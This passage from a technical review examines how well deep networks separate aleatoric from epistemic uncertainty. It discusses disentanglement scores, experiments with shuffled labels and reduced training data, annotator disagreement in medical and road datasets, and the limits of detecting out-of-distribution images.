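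The objection also applies to low correlations. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* took its near-zero correlations as confirmation that its estimates were separate. If hard-to-see objects are also rare in the training data, good estimates of the two uncertainties should correlate.

### Four conditions and an error score

De Jong and colleagues propose four conditions that a good pair of estimates should meet:

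- The aleatoric estimate follows aleatoric uncertainty.
- The epistemic estimate follows epistemic uncertainty.
- The aleatoric estimate does not follow epistemic uncertainty, in data where the two true uncertainties are unrelated.
- The epistemic estimate does not follow aleatoric uncertainty, in data where the two true uncertainties are unrelated.

They call the first two conditions *consistency* and the last two *orthogonality*. Mucsányi and colleagues had already listed nearly the same conditions, but without the restriction to data where the true uncertainties are unrelated. The restriction matters because when the true uncertainties are correlated, even a perfect aleatoric estimate will correlate with epistemic uncertainty and so fail the unrestricted version.

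To apply the conditions, de Jong and colleagues change one true uncertainty at a time. They vary epistemic uncertainty through the amount of training data and aleatoric uncertainty through the share of wrong labels. Neither uncertainty can be observed, so they use the fall in accuracy as a stand-in for whichever one they are changing. They then combine four correlations into the *Uncertainty Disentanglement Error*:

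$$
\mathrm{UDE} = \tfrac14\Big(|\rho(u_a,U_a)-1| + |\rho(u_e,U_e)-1| + |\rho(u_a,U_e)| + |\rho(u_e,U_a)|\Big)
$$

The score is zero when each estimate follows its own uncertainty perfectly and the other one not at all. For an ensemble of ten small networks on CIFAR-10 with the entropy decomposition, the four correlations were 0.927, 0.958, -0.902 and 0.312, in the order of the formula. The error is therefore

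$$
\tfrac14\,(0.073 + 0.042 + 0.902 + 0.312) = 0.332
$$

A network could report its total uncertainty as both its aleatoric and its epistemic estimate. Each experiment changes only one true uncertainty, and the total changes with it, so the first two terms are 0 and the last two are 1, which gives an error of 0.5. Two estimates that track neither true uncertainty also have an error of 0.5, because the first two terms are then 1 and the last two are 0. A method with an error near 0.5 therefore does no better than one that doesn't try to separate the two uncertainties.

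### Training with less data

For the epistemic experiment, de Jong and colleagues trained networks on seven amounts of data, from 1% to 100% of a dataset. For the aleatoric experiment, they shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels in steps of ten percentage points. They compared the entropy decomposition with logit noise on four datasets: CIFAR-10, small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), chemical measurements of wine, and recordings of brain signals. They ran each experiment several times.

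These are some of the correlations for CIFAR-10:

| Formula | Source of samples | Epistemic estimate with less data (ideal: 1) | Aleatoric estimate with less data (ideal: 0) | Aleatoric estimate with more label noise (ideal: 1) | Epistemic estimate with more label noise (ideal: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy decomposition | Ensemble | 0.958 | -0.902 | 0.927 | 0.312 |
| Entropy decomposition | Dropout | 0.994 | -0.876 | 0.933 | 0.266 |
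| Entropy decomposition | Flipout | 0.899 | 0.130 | 0.585 | 0.484 |
| Logit noise | Ensemble | 0.106 | -0.900 | 0.974 | 0.996 |
| Logit noise | Dropout | 0.130 | -0.852 | 0.962 | 0.975 |
| Logit noise | Flipout | 0.848 | 0.453 | 0.751 | 0.725 |

With the entropy decomposition, the epistemic estimate rose as data became scarce, as it should. For ensembles and dropout, the aleatoric estimate fell, which is why the correlation is negative and why the images would appear cleaner when a network was trained on very little data. The aleatoric estimate should have stayed the same, because the images and their labels were as noisy as before.

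Mucsányi and colleagues found the opposite when they repeated part of this experiment. The average aleatoric estimate of their CIFAR-10 ensemble fell from 0.235 with 10% of the data to 0.103 with half and 0.084 with all of it. The epistemic estimate fell from 0.161 to 0.037. Wimmer and colleagues had also found that the aleatoric estimate fell in most cases as the training set grew.

The training schedule may explain the disagreement. De Jong and colleagues trained for more passes when there were fewer images, so a network with 1% of the data saw each image 100 times as often. It can memorise those few images and become overconfident about new ones, which lowers the entropy of its predictions. On an artificial dataset, de Jong and colleagues found that keeping the number of passes fixed left networks undertrained on small samples and raised the aleatoric estimate. They chose the longer schedule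 to prevent this.

The two teams also used different networks, so the schedule is only one possible cause. Whatever the cause, the amount of training data affected the aleatoric estimate, and the data alone did not reliably determine whether the estimate rose or fell.

### Shuffling the labels

With both formulas, the aleatoric estimate rose as the labels became noisier, but the epistemic estimates differed. With the entropy decomposition, the epistemic estimate's correlation with label noise on CIFAR-10 was 0.312 for the ensemble and 0.266 for dropout. With the logit-noise formula, it was 0.996 for the ensemble and 0.975 for dropout. The ensemble's epistemic estimate from the logit-noise formula therefore tracked label noise almost perfectly and scarce data hardly at all, although an epistemic estimate should do the reverse.

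The formula itself can produce this result, because it passes the epistemic variance through the noise-and-softmax step and uses the entropy of the output as the epistemic uncertainty. Suppose that all members of an ensemble output the same logits, and that the logits for "pedestrian" and "sign" are equal. Because the members agree, the epistemic variance is zero and no noise is added. But the softmax still gives each class a probability of one half, so the formula gives an epistemic uncertainty of 1 bit, the maximum for two classes.

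The entropy decomposition does not have this fault, but its good result on CIFAR-10 did not hold on every dataset. On the brain signals, its epistemic estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with label noise for all four sources of samples. On CIFAR-10, the epistemic estimate fell when every label was shuffled. De Jong and colleagues attribute this to the task having become meaningless, and the cap on the sum of the two estimates would also tend to lower the epistemic estimate.

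Whether the epistemic estimate should stay constant as label noise increases depends on the measure. Suppose someone estimates a coin's bias from 100 tosses. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/100} = 0.03$ if the coin comes up heads 90% of the time, and 0.05 if it is fair. The fair coin is noisier and its bias is less certain, so by this measure epistemic uncertainty should rise with noise. Mutual information divides the variance by the probabilities and comes to about 1/200, or 0.005 nats, for both coins. Some response to label noise may therefore be correct for a variance-based estimate, even though it counts as an error in the score.

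The error, averaged over the four datasets, ranged from 0.363 to 0.460 for the entropy decomposition and from 0.507 to 0.729 for logit noise. By this score, logit noise was no better on average than reporting total uncertainty twice. De Jong and colleagues recommend ensembles with the entropy decomposition, although Flipout had the lowest average error, at 0.363 compared with 0.434 for ensembles.

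That result is odd because Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori had warned against Flipout, whose epistemic estimate was almost zero in their study. The two studies set up Flipout differently, which may be the reason. Correlation also ignores the size of a change, so an epistemic estimate that rises from 0.0001 to 0.0002 for the right inputs scores as well as one that rises from 1 to 2, even if it is too small to be useful.

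*Not Just How Much, But Where* uses a measure that does take size into account, dividing the percentage change in the epistemic estimate by the percentage change in the aleatoric estimate when labels become noisier. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, with a pretrained network whose main layers stayed fixed, the ratio for mutual information was 1.83, so the epistemic estimate changed proportionally more than the aleatoric one, although the experiment altered only the labels.

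### The ImageNet ensemble

A full set of experiments for one method means training it 54 times, which is impractical on ImageNet. de Jong and colleagues therefore used a shorter version there, with four amounts of data from 25% to 100%, four levels of label noise from 0% to 75%, and one run. They trained an ensemble of three ResNeXt-50 networks, a variant of ResNet, from random starting weights. With the entropy decomposition, the four terms of the error were:

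| Test | Error term |
|---|---|
| Aleatoric estimate follows label noise | 0.001 |
| Epistemic estimate follows scarce data | 0.026 |
| Aleatoric estimate follows scarce data | 0.947 |
| Epistemic estimate follows label noise | 0.015 |

All four terms should be zero. The epistemic estimate passes both of its tests, but the aleatoric estimate clearly fails one of its two. One sentence in the paper reverses the aleatoric result, but the abstract and discussion agree with these numbers. The total error of 0.248 looks moderate only because it averages a nearly perfect estimate with an entangled one.

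The choice of formula mattered here as well. The correlation with label noise was 0.687 for an epistemic estimate based on pairwise divergence between the members' predictions, and 0.635 for one based on the variance between members. The correlation of 0.015 for mutual information is much better, and it is the strongest evidence so far that an epistemic estimate on a large dataset can be unaffected by a change in noise.

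The near-zero correlation is still weak evidence in one respect, because it comes from four points. It means only that the epistemic estimate had no overall upward or downward trend. If the estimate took the values 1, 2, 2 and 1 at four evenly spaced levels of accuracy, the correlation would be exactly zero, even though the estimate doubled and then halved. On CIFAR-10 the estimate did fall at the highest noise level, so a similar rise and fall is a real possibility here.

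The 0.947 shows that the aleatoric estimate changed in step with accuracy when data became scarce, but not by how much. The estimate could have changed by 1%, which would hardly matter to an engineer, or by half. The table also omits the sign, so the estimate may have risen or fallen.

Shuffled labels are also a poor substitute for sensor noise. The grain in a photograph taken at dusk is a visible sign that the image is harder to classify, but a clear photograph contains no sign that its label has been swapped. The networks only had to learn that labels in general were less reliable, not which images were difficult. Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, make a similar criticism of an earlier test that flipped labels at random in street scenes, pointing out that a simple hand-written rule could reproduce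 this kind of ambiguity perfectly.

### Pretrained networks

Many engineers fine-tune a pretrained network on their own data. De Jong and colleagues tested this with an ensemble of three ResNet18 networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The error was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for the ensemble trained from scratch. Both correlations that should have been zero were above 0.9, and the epistemic estimates were very small. A network that output its total uncertainty as both estimates would score 0.5, so by that comparison this ensemble did not separate the two uncertainties at all.

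Most of the increase comes from the epistemic estimate's stronger correlation with label noise, which was 0.312 in the ensemble trained from scratch and at least 0.904 in the pretrained one. The aleatoric estimate was already strongly related to the amount of data in both ensembles, but when data was scarce it fell in the one trained from scratch and rose in the pretrained one.

The epistemic estimates were probably small because all three pretrained networks started from the same weights and differed only in their later training and perhaps in a newly added output layer. When networks hardly disagree, anything that affects their predictions can also account for most of their disagreement.

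However, the ensembles differed in more than pretraining. The one trained from scratch had ten members instead of three, and each was a much smaller network with three convolutional layers. Any of these differences could have affected the result. The gap may also be smaller than it appears, because in their main results de Jong and colleagues report an average error of 0.415 over repeated runs for the ensemble trained from scratch, not 0.332. A three-member ResNet18 ensemble trained from scratch would have been a fairer comparison.

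De Jong and colleagues suggest that pretraining may explain why Mucsányi and colleagues found differences between ImageNet, where they used pretrained networks, and CIFAR-10, where they started from random weights. But pretraining cannot explain the high correlations themselves, because for most methods they were at least as high on CIFAR-10.

Results on CIFAR-10 are a poor guide to ImageNet in other ways too. On nine of thirteen tasks, the rank correlation between methods' performance on the two datasets was below 0.5. For agreement with annotators it was 0.084, so a method's rank on one dataset barely predicted its rank on the other. Most of de Jong and colleagues' results therefore call for caution, since only one of their ensembles was trained on ImageNet.

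Entanglement also depends on the settings within a single method. De Jong and colleagues varied the dropout rate of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 from 0.1 to 0.9 and found the lowest disentanglement error at 0.6. Accuracy hardly changed up to a rate of 0.5, so an engineer could reduce entanglement with little loss of accuracy by tuning the rate. But two teams using the same method on the same data can get different degrees of entanglement if their dropout rates differ.

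### Averages and individual images

The error score assumes that each estimate has a linear relation to accuracy. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest rank correlation for measures with a nonlinear relation. Nonlinearity probably has little effect on the score. An epistemic estimate that halves with each equal step in accuracy, from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1, still has a correlation of 0.96 with the loss of accuracy, so it would add only 0.01 to the score.

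A more serious limit, which they also acknowledge, is that the score is based on averages over a whole test set. Suppose an ensemble's average epistemic estimate rises when data are scarce and stays constant when labels are noisy. Within each ensemble, the images with the highest epistemic estimates could still have the highest aleatoric estimates. The ensemble would then pass the epistemic tests, but its estimates would not show why it was uncertain about a particular image.

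The result of 0.015 therefore does not refute the correlations of 0.78 to 0.99. Mucsányi and colleagues compared different images given to the same network, while de Jong and colleagues compared networks trained under different conditions. A car uses one network to judge one image after another, so the comparison between images is closer to its situation, though harder to interpret.

De Jong and colleagues ran one test on individual images but left it out of the score. They removed a class from the training data and measured how well each estimate separated images of that class from the others. They expected the epistemic estimate to do this well and the aleatoric estimate to do no better than chance. For the CIFAR-10 ensemble with the entropy decomposition, the AUROC was 0.701 for the epistemic estimate and 0.689 for the aleatoric one. Averaged over the four datasets, the two were nearly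 equal, at 0.741 and 0.743.

It may be too strict to expect the aleatoric estimate to do no better than chance at detecting unfamiliar objects. If an ensemble has never seen a truck, each member may split its probability between "car" and "ship", which gives it high entropy. De Jong and colleagues suggest that the network maps unfamiliar images to the same internal features as familiar ones. If so, no formula applied to its outputs could tell them apart. They excluded this test from their error score because the two estimates behaved so similarly with every method. A low score therefore does not show that the epistemic estimate can recognise objects missing from the training data, which is the main use people have in mind for it.

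## Images outlined by several experts

Researchers can use labels from several people to test whether an aleatoric estimate is higher in the ambiguous parts of an image, which they cannot do with shuffled labels. If four radiologists outline the same tumour, most pixels get four identical labels, while pixels near a blurred edge get a mixture. The share of radiologists who mark a pixel as tumour is a rough estimate of $p(y \mid x)$ at that pixel, obtained independently of the network being tested.

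Researchers usually turn the experts' outlines into a map of variances. If a share $q$ of the annotators marks a pixel, its variance is $q(1-q)$. With four annotators, this is 0 when all agree, 0.19 when one differs and 0.25 when they split evenly. The test score is the correlation between this map and the network's uncertainty map over all pixels. The aleatoric estimate should score high and the epistemic estimate lower.

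Most of these images are medical, partly because outlines of tumours guide treatment and hospitals have experts who can draw them. Road images take longer to label because they contain many objects. According to *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), finely labelling one street image took more than an hour and a half, so four independent versions would take over six hours.

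The Cityscapes annotators also had instructions to mark unclear regions as "void". When they labelled some images twice, 98% of the pixels that were not void in either version received the same class both times, so this figure measures agreement on the clear parts of the street.

Medical scans and street images both have blurred borders, and the networks and formulas used on them are much the same, so a formula that mixes the two uncertainties on scans may well do so on street images. But the scans in these tests are usually cropped around a single structure, whereas a street image contains dozens of objects at different distances, many of them partly hidden. The medical results are therefore a poor guide to how well the estimates would work on a half-hidden pedestrian.

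### Lung scans and streets with invented ambiguity

*ValUES* (Kahl, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) tested the noise claim with annotator disagreement and the shift claim with dataset shift, and checked both the aleatoric and epistemic estimates in each test.

The experiments used three kinds of data. In simulated 3D images of spheres with blurred edges, three artificial annotators drew the border in different places. The lung scans came from LIDC-IDRI, a public collection in which up to four radiologists outlined each nodule, a small growth in the lung. For street scenes, the networks trained on images from the video game GTA V, and real Cityscapes images served as the shifted data.

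The street images had only one set of labels, so Kahl and colleagues added ambiguity artificially. For each of five classes, including cars and people, they switched the label to a made-up second class with a probability of one third. *Modeling Multimodal Aleatoric Uncertainty in Segmentation with Mixture of Stochastic Experts* (2022) notes, for a similar dataset, that five such switches give 32 possible labellings of each image.

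These are the results for an ensemble of five networks with the entropy decomposition. The AUROC columns measure how well each estimate detected shifted images, using the most uncertain patch of each image:

| Data | Correlation with annotators, aleatoric | Correlation with annotators, epistemic | AUROC for shift, aleatoric | AUROC for shift, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated spheres | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
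| Lung, solid to non-solid nodules | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Lung, benign to malignant nodules | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Streets, game to real images | 0.27 | -0.23 | 0.29 | 0.91 |

The expected estimate does better in seven of the eight comparisons and ties in the other, but the gap between the two correlations is much smaller for the lungs than for the spheres. Kahl and colleagues used only nodules that all four radiologists had outlined, so the radiologists disagreed mostly at the borders. Networks also tend to disagree with each other at borders, so even an epistemic estimate that works well could match the radiologists' disagreement fairly closely there.

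The correlation of 0.27 on street images is low given how simple the artificial ambiguity is. With odds of one to two, every car pixel should have an entropy of 0.92 bits, whether the car is in plain view or in fog. Kahl and colleagues attribute the low correlation to networks that highlighted the edges of objects instead of their whole area.

The AUROC of 0.29 means that the aleatoric estimate was usually lower on the real images than on the game images. They count a low value as success because an aleatoric estimate should not detect shift, but an estimate that ignores shift would score about 0.5. When they summed the same uncertainty maps over the whole image instead of taking the worst patch, the score was 0.67, so the way they combined the pixels reversed the result.

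The tie on malignant nodules also depends on this choice. When Kahl and colleagues averaged only the pixels above a threshold, the aleatoric estimate scored 0.53 and the epistemic one 0.75. On the spheres, the training data mattered more. An ensemble trained without ambiguity detected shift almost equally well with either estimate, at 0.94 and 0.95. An aleatoric estimate may therefore seem unaffected by shift only when the familiar images are already ambiguous.

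In *ValUES*, Kahl and colleagues also tested the estimates on five practical tasks. One was finding images that the network had segmented badly. Total uncertainty should in theory work best for this, since either kind can cause mistakes, but the epistemic estimate did better on the lung scans and the aleatoric one on the street images. Christensen and colleagues later described *ValUES* as showing that the theoretically recommended measure is often not the best one. Kahl and colleagues summarize their results more mildly, writing that the measures "mostly do behave as expected", but that separation on simulated data does not necessarily carry over to real data.

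Their results also settled a smaller dispute about *test-time augmentation*, which runs a network on flipped or slightly noisy copies of an image and compares the outputs. Two widely cited studies had said it captures aleatoric uncertainty and a third had said it captures epistemic uncertainty, but none gave direct evidence. Kahl and colleagues found that the spread between the copies behaved much like the disagreement in an ensemble. On the lung scans, the spread and the ensemble disagreement had correlations of 0.38 and 0.39 with the annotators.

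### Nineteen combinations on three sets of scans

Christensen and colleagues criticise *ValUES* partly for testing methods for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately, although engineers can combine them. They therefore paired four ways of modelling aleatoric uncertainty with five ways of handling epistemic uncertainty. They excluded one of the 20 pairs, an ordinary network with no epistemic method, because it gives only one prediction per image, leaving 19.

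An ordinary softmax network was the simplest of the four aleatoric models. The other three can produce several plausible outlines for the same image with the same weights. A *stochastic segmentation network* samples the class scores of all pixels together, so that neighbouring pixels change together. A *probabilistic U-Net* samples a few hidden numbers that determine the outline. A diffusion model starts from random noise and gradually turns it into an outline.

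For the epistemic part, they used an ensemble of five networks, dropout, one of two versions of SWAG, or no method. SWAG fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights that a single network passes through late in training, then samples new weights from that distribution.

To compute the estimates, Christensen and colleagues first average the outlines that come from the same weights. They then apply the entropy decomposition to these averages, so variation between outlines counts as aleatoric and variation between sets of weights as epistemic.

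They trained all 19 combinations on three datasets and repeated the experiments five times:

| Dataset | Images | Annotators per image | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules in CT scans | 15,096 | 4 | Added blur, noise or contrast changes |
| Tumours behind the nose in MRI scans | 2,260 | 4 | Added noise and scanning artifacts |
| Optic disc and cup in eye photographs | 1,345 | 5 | Photographs from two other cameras |

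The aleatoric estimate was used to predict annotator disagreement, the epistemic estimate to detect distribution shift, and the total of the two for calibration. A well-calibrated network that is 80% confident about a group of pixels labels 80% of them correctly.

In most cases, the estimate that theory recommends did better than the alternative. Ensembles were best overall. The next table gives the average rank of some combinations across the three tasks, where 1 is the best possible and 19 the worst:

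| Aleatoric model | Epistemic method | Lung | Tumour | Eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Ensemble | 4.8 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Softmax | Dropout | 10.5 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Diffusion | Ensemble | 3.7 | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| Diffusion | Dropout | 5.6 | 9.5 | 11.9 |
| Probabilistic U-Net | Ensemble | 8.4 | 12.6 | 6.9 |
| Probabilistic U-Net | None | 15.2 | 18.3 | 15.7 |

Replacing dropout with an ensemble improved the rank every time. Christensen and colleagues give the usual explanation, that separately trained networks differ more from one another than samples from a single training run do. For most uses, they recommend an ensemble of ordinary softmax networks because it is the simplest combination that includes an ensemble.

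The disagreement test compares one pixel at a time, which helps explain why the ordinary network did so well against models designed to reproduce several outlines. Suppose two radiologists outline a nodule and two see none. An ordinary network can give every pixel in the nodule a probability of one half, while a diffusion model can draw the whole nodule half the time and nothing the other half. Both get the same score, although only the diffusion model represents that the pixels belong together. For a car, a prediction of either a whole pedestrian or nothing would be more useful than a patch of pixels that each have a one-half probability of being part of a pedestrian.

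### What the entanglement proxy measures

To compare entanglement across tasks, Christensen and colleagues use a number they call the *entanglement proxy*. Let $U_c$ be the score of the estimate that theory recommends for a task, and $U_i$ the score of the alternative:

$$
\Delta = s\,\frac{\arctan(U_c/U_i)-\pi/4}{\pi/4}
$$

The sign $s$ is 1 when a higher score is better and -1 for calibration error, where lower is better. If the two scores are equal, the ratio is 1, its arctangent is $\pi/4$, and the proxy is zero. A positive value means the recommended estimate did better. For the correlations of 0.49 and 0.39 on the lung scans in *ValUES*, the proxy would be 0.14.

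The proxy ranges from -1 to 1, but a perfect result need not come near 1. If an epistemic estimate detected every shifted image and the aleatoric estimate did no better than chance, the AUROCs would be 1 and 0.5 and the proxy would be 0.41. The proxy would reach 1 only if the aleatoric estimate had an AUROC of zero. It would then rank every shifted image below every familiar one, so it would respond to shift as strongly as possible, but in the wrong direction.

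The proxy also depends only on the ratio of the two scores, so correlations of 0.06 and 0.05 give the same value as 0.6 and 0.5. When a score is negative, the result can fall outside the scale. The street correlations of 0.27 and -0.23, for example, give -2.1, which also has the wrong sign.

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy does not measure how strongly the two estimates depend on each other, and that the task and network size can affect its value. They advise using it only to compare models tested in the same way. Ensembles had the best proxy values on average.

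Even that comparison may penalise a good aleatoric estimate, because blur and noise may raise both kinds of uncertainty, as with the damaged ImageNet photographs. If the aleatoric estimate correctly rises, it will detect the damaged images and lower the proxy. The change of camera in the eye photographs is more realistic but may have the same effect.

### Small epistemic estimates and clustered results

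In every combination that included an epistemic method, the average epistemic estimate was less than a fifth of the aleatoric one, even on shifted images. It therefore made up at most 17% of the total, so total uncertainty was almost the same as aleatoric uncertainty. Shrinking epistemic estimates are also a wider problem in large networks.

Christensen and colleagues think the small size of the epistemic estimate relative to the aleatoric one is a likely source of entanglement. It clearly matters for calibration, because the total can be barely larger than the aleatoric estimate. Size alone is harmless for the other two tasks, since multiplying an estimate by a constant changes neither its AUROC nor its correlation with the annotators. Christensen's team tried enlarging the epistemic estimate before adding it to the aleatoric one, but it didn't help.

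They found more direct signs of entanglement in shift detection. If the estimates were separate, how well a combination detects shift should depend mainly on its epistemic method. The ensembles fit this pattern and formed their own group, but the other combinations also grouped by aleatoric model, especially on the lung scans.

Part of this may have a less worrying explanation, because changing the aleatoric model also changes the network and its training. For example, the probabilistic U-Net has two extra networks, and the diffusion model learns to remove noise. Either difference could change how much the sampled predictions disagree, even if the formula separated the two uncertainties perfectly.

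Christensen and colleagues disagree with *ValUES* about how to interpret the combinations with no epistemic method. In that paper, Kahl and colleagues applied the decomposition to a stochastic segmentation network alone. Because the network's samples are supposed to differ as annotators do, they swapped the usual names, treating the spread between samples as aleatoric and the average entropy as epistemic. Christensen and colleagues object that the swap has no established theoretical basis, and they found no clear pattern in their own results even with the names swapped.

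The results in *ValUES* support the swap in some cases, with the spread between samples measuring aleatoric uncertainty and the average entropy measuring epistemic uncertainty. On street scenes, the spread had a correlation of 0.70 with the artificial ambiguity, compared with 0.05 for the average entropy. But on one set of lung scans, the average entropy matched the radiologists' disagreement better, with a correlation of 0.64 compared with 0.59 for the spread. The swap seems to work when a whole object is ambiguous, but not when only its border is.

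### What annotators disagree about

All these tests depend on annotator disagreement being a good measure of aleatoric uncertainty. That is more plausible for the lung scans than for most data. *Modeling Multimodal Aleatoric Uncertainty in Segmentation with Mixture of Stochastic Experts* notes that the radiologists could see each other's anonymized marks and then revise their own, and it treats the remaining disagreement as true ambiguity.

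The review should have removed many careless mistakes, such as overlooked nodules, but it would not remove differences in skill or habit. Some radiologists may also have changed a correct mark to match their colleagues.

The same collection can also give quite different tests. Kahl and colleagues used 901 nodules that all four radiologists had outlined. Christensen and colleagues used two-dimensional slices in which up to three of the four outlines could be empty, and report that most of the disagreement was about whether a nodule was present. They consider this a flaw because differences in the outline then matter little. Some of this disagreement may still be about borders. If one radiologist thinks a nodule ends a few millimetres higher than another does, the slices in between will have a nodule in one set of labels and nothing in the other.

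Four people are also too few to measure disagreement well. If 10% of all radiologists would mark a certain spot, the chance that none of the four marks it is $0.9^4 = 0.66$, so about two thirds of such spots would appear unambiguous. If two of the four mark a spot, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 0.15 to 0.85. As with the ImageNet labels, this random error limits the correlation that even a perfect estimate can reach.

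One annotator's labels can also vary over time. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), an annotator rated how far cloud hid the view in 232 camera frames and rated them again about three months later. The annotator changed 54% of the labels. Most changes were small, and where both ratings gave a degree of visibility, 94% of the pairs were at most one step apart. A one-step difference between two annotators may therefore be no larger than the difference between one annotator's own ratings.

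*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), based on interviews with people who build perception systems, attributes disagreement among annotators to vague guidelines and inconsistent interpretation as well as subjective judgement. Clearer guidelines could remove some of this disagreement without changing the image, for example when annotators have to guess the outline of a half-hidden pedestrian.

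*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) takes the opposite view, that variation between annotators reflects real differences in how people perceive the world and "isn't noise". This is convincing for one of its examples, whether a request is polite, because there may be no answer beyond what people think. It's less convincing for a dark shape behind a parked car, which either is or is not a pedestrian.

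The two views partly concern different labels. If $y$ is the answer that a randomly chosen annotator would give, disagreement is aleatoric uncertainty by definition, including the part caused by carelessness. If $y$ is what is really there, disagreement is only a proxy for aleatoric uncertainty. An inexperienced annotator may be unsure about an image that an expert finds easy, and that uncertainty is epistemic, though it is the person's rather than the network's. *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which the ambiguity people perceived in a task depended on their familiarity with the data and did not match their performance.

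Agreement between annotators can also mislead. For *BhopalMLS* (2026), a set of lidar scans of Indian streets, annotators revised their work until they disagreed on less than 0.5% of the points. The paper still attributes much of the remaining error on ground and fencing to real ambiguity in such streets, and warns that agreement can't reveal a mistake that both annotators made. If a network gave a high aleatoric estimate for a fence whose label the annotators had eventually agreed on, a test based on the final labels would count the estimate as wrong, perhaps unfairly.

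### Several labels for road images

Road datasets with several labels per object have begun to appear. Choosing a class takes only seconds, so collecting repeated votes takes much less time than collecting repeated outlines. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, had at least 11 people judge each possible pedestrian in a set of KITTI images. The annotators disagreed most about distant people, people in poor light, and crowds in which people hid one another. Under the usual interpretation, these cases should have high aleatoric uncertainty.

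How annotators were asked affected their votes. In the simplest method, 11 people judged whether an object was a pedestrian. In a more careful method, they answered separate questions about whether it was a real human and what the person was doing, and more answers were collected when people disagreed. The simple question introduced several hundred errors compared with the final labels. Even with 11 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the share of "yes" votes was 0.41 wide on average. Some annotators drew boxes around the whole body and others around only the visible part, because no guideline covered partly hidden people.

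Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, extended this to all the KITTI classes, Cityscapes and two collections of everyday photographs. The number of labelled objects in KITTI rose from 39,597 to 63,348. Compared with the new labels, the old ones lacked 22,710 objects and had 7,167 badly placed boxes, but only 1,026 wrong classes.

Much of this difference comes from the labelling instructions. In the larger part of KITTI, about 72% of the missing objects were in "don't care" regions, which the original annotators had deliberately left unlabelled, and many of the others were small. Differences between the two sets of labels would therefore reflect labelling rules more than the difficulty of telling a pedestrian from a cyclist.

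Exact ties between classes were very rare, at 0.06% of boxes in Cityscapes and 0.05% in KITTI, but these figures can understate how many road users are hard to classify. With 11 votes, two classes can tie only if at least one person chooses something else, and a split of six to five doesn't count as a tie although it is almost as ambiguous.

The design of the task can also hide disagreement. Annotators saw a suggested class and tended to accept it, so Penquitt and colleagues repeated part of the work without suggestions. Suggesting a class raised its share of the votes by an average of 6 percentage points in Cityscapes and by 17 points for kitchen objects in the everyday photographs, but there was no such bias in KITTI. Penquitt and colleagues partly corrected for the effect, but two road datasets can still show different amounts of disagreement for reasons unrelated to the images.

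They then compared the votes with the class probabilities of six detectors. For correctly located objects in one collection of everyday photographs, the distance between votes and probabilities ranged from 0.26 to 0.63, where 0 means identical. The distance between votes collected with and without a suggestion was around 0.1. The detectors therefore did not reproduce human uncertainty well. But this comparison uses a single set of probabilities for each object, without separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates, so it doesn't test whether a detector can tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart.

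Annotators can also disagree about what a car should do. In *CoLT-Drive* (2026), three annotators listed the acceptable actions for each of 1,768 driving scenes. Their lists differed in 21% of all scenes and in 36% of those with a hazard on the road, where they had to weigh staying in lane, steering around the obstacle and stopping. A better sensor would not settle such disagreements, because two people can see the same obstacle equally clearly and still disagree about whether to stop. The dataset resolves each disagreement into one final list, so a network trained on the final lists would not learn how often people differed.

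A high aleatoric estimate for a road user may point to a bad label, not only to a sensor problem. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) uses a detector's aleatoric estimates for box positions to direct people who check KITTI labels, treating high values as a sign of both difficult objects and faulty boxes. Correcting the labels of the selected images before the experiment added 430 boxes to the original 566 and removed 41.

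The new votes cover only an object's class. Penquitt and colleagues did not collect enough independent boxes per object to measure how much people differ about its position, because that would have exceeded their budget of 5,000 hours. The variance heads in the detector studies predict uncertainty about position, so these votes can't be used to check them.

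## What epistemic estimates detect when the data change

Votes from several annotators can test whether aleatoric estimates track noise, but testing whether epistemic estimates detect shift requires images that differ from the training data in a known way. In a *semantic shift*, the images show classes that were not in the training data, such as a deer for a network trained only on vehicles and people. In a *covariate shift*, the classes are the same but look different, such as pedestrians in fog. A car will encounter both, and an epistemic estimate that detects one may miss the other.

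### Uncertain labels and unfamiliar images

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a network trained only to tell familiar classes apart is unsuited to detecting unfamiliar ones. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs receives a picture of an aeroplane. Its training rewarded only features that separate cats from dogs. If the aeroplane shares some of the features that indicate a dog, the classifier may label it a dog with high confidence.

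A classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels fits an image best, whereas detecting a shift means deciding whether the image came from a different source than the training data. Using this uncertainty to detect a shift can therefore produce false alarms on familiar images that are hard to label, and miss unfamiliar images that the classifier confidently mislabels.

An ensemble may not help. Suppose a single feature separates dogs from cats, and two members have learned weights of 2.0 and 2.2 for it. If an image of an aeroplane has a value of 3 on this feature, its scores for "dog" are 6 and 6.6, which correspond to probabilities of 0.998 and 0.999. The training data determined the weight well, so the members agree and the epistemic estimate is almost zero.

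Li and colleagues produced such errors in small networks. One network, trained to tell cars from trucks, labelled dogs as trucks with nearly the same confidence as real trucks. Another was trained to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and reached 95% accuracy. Its internal features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis method, which relies on such features, detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

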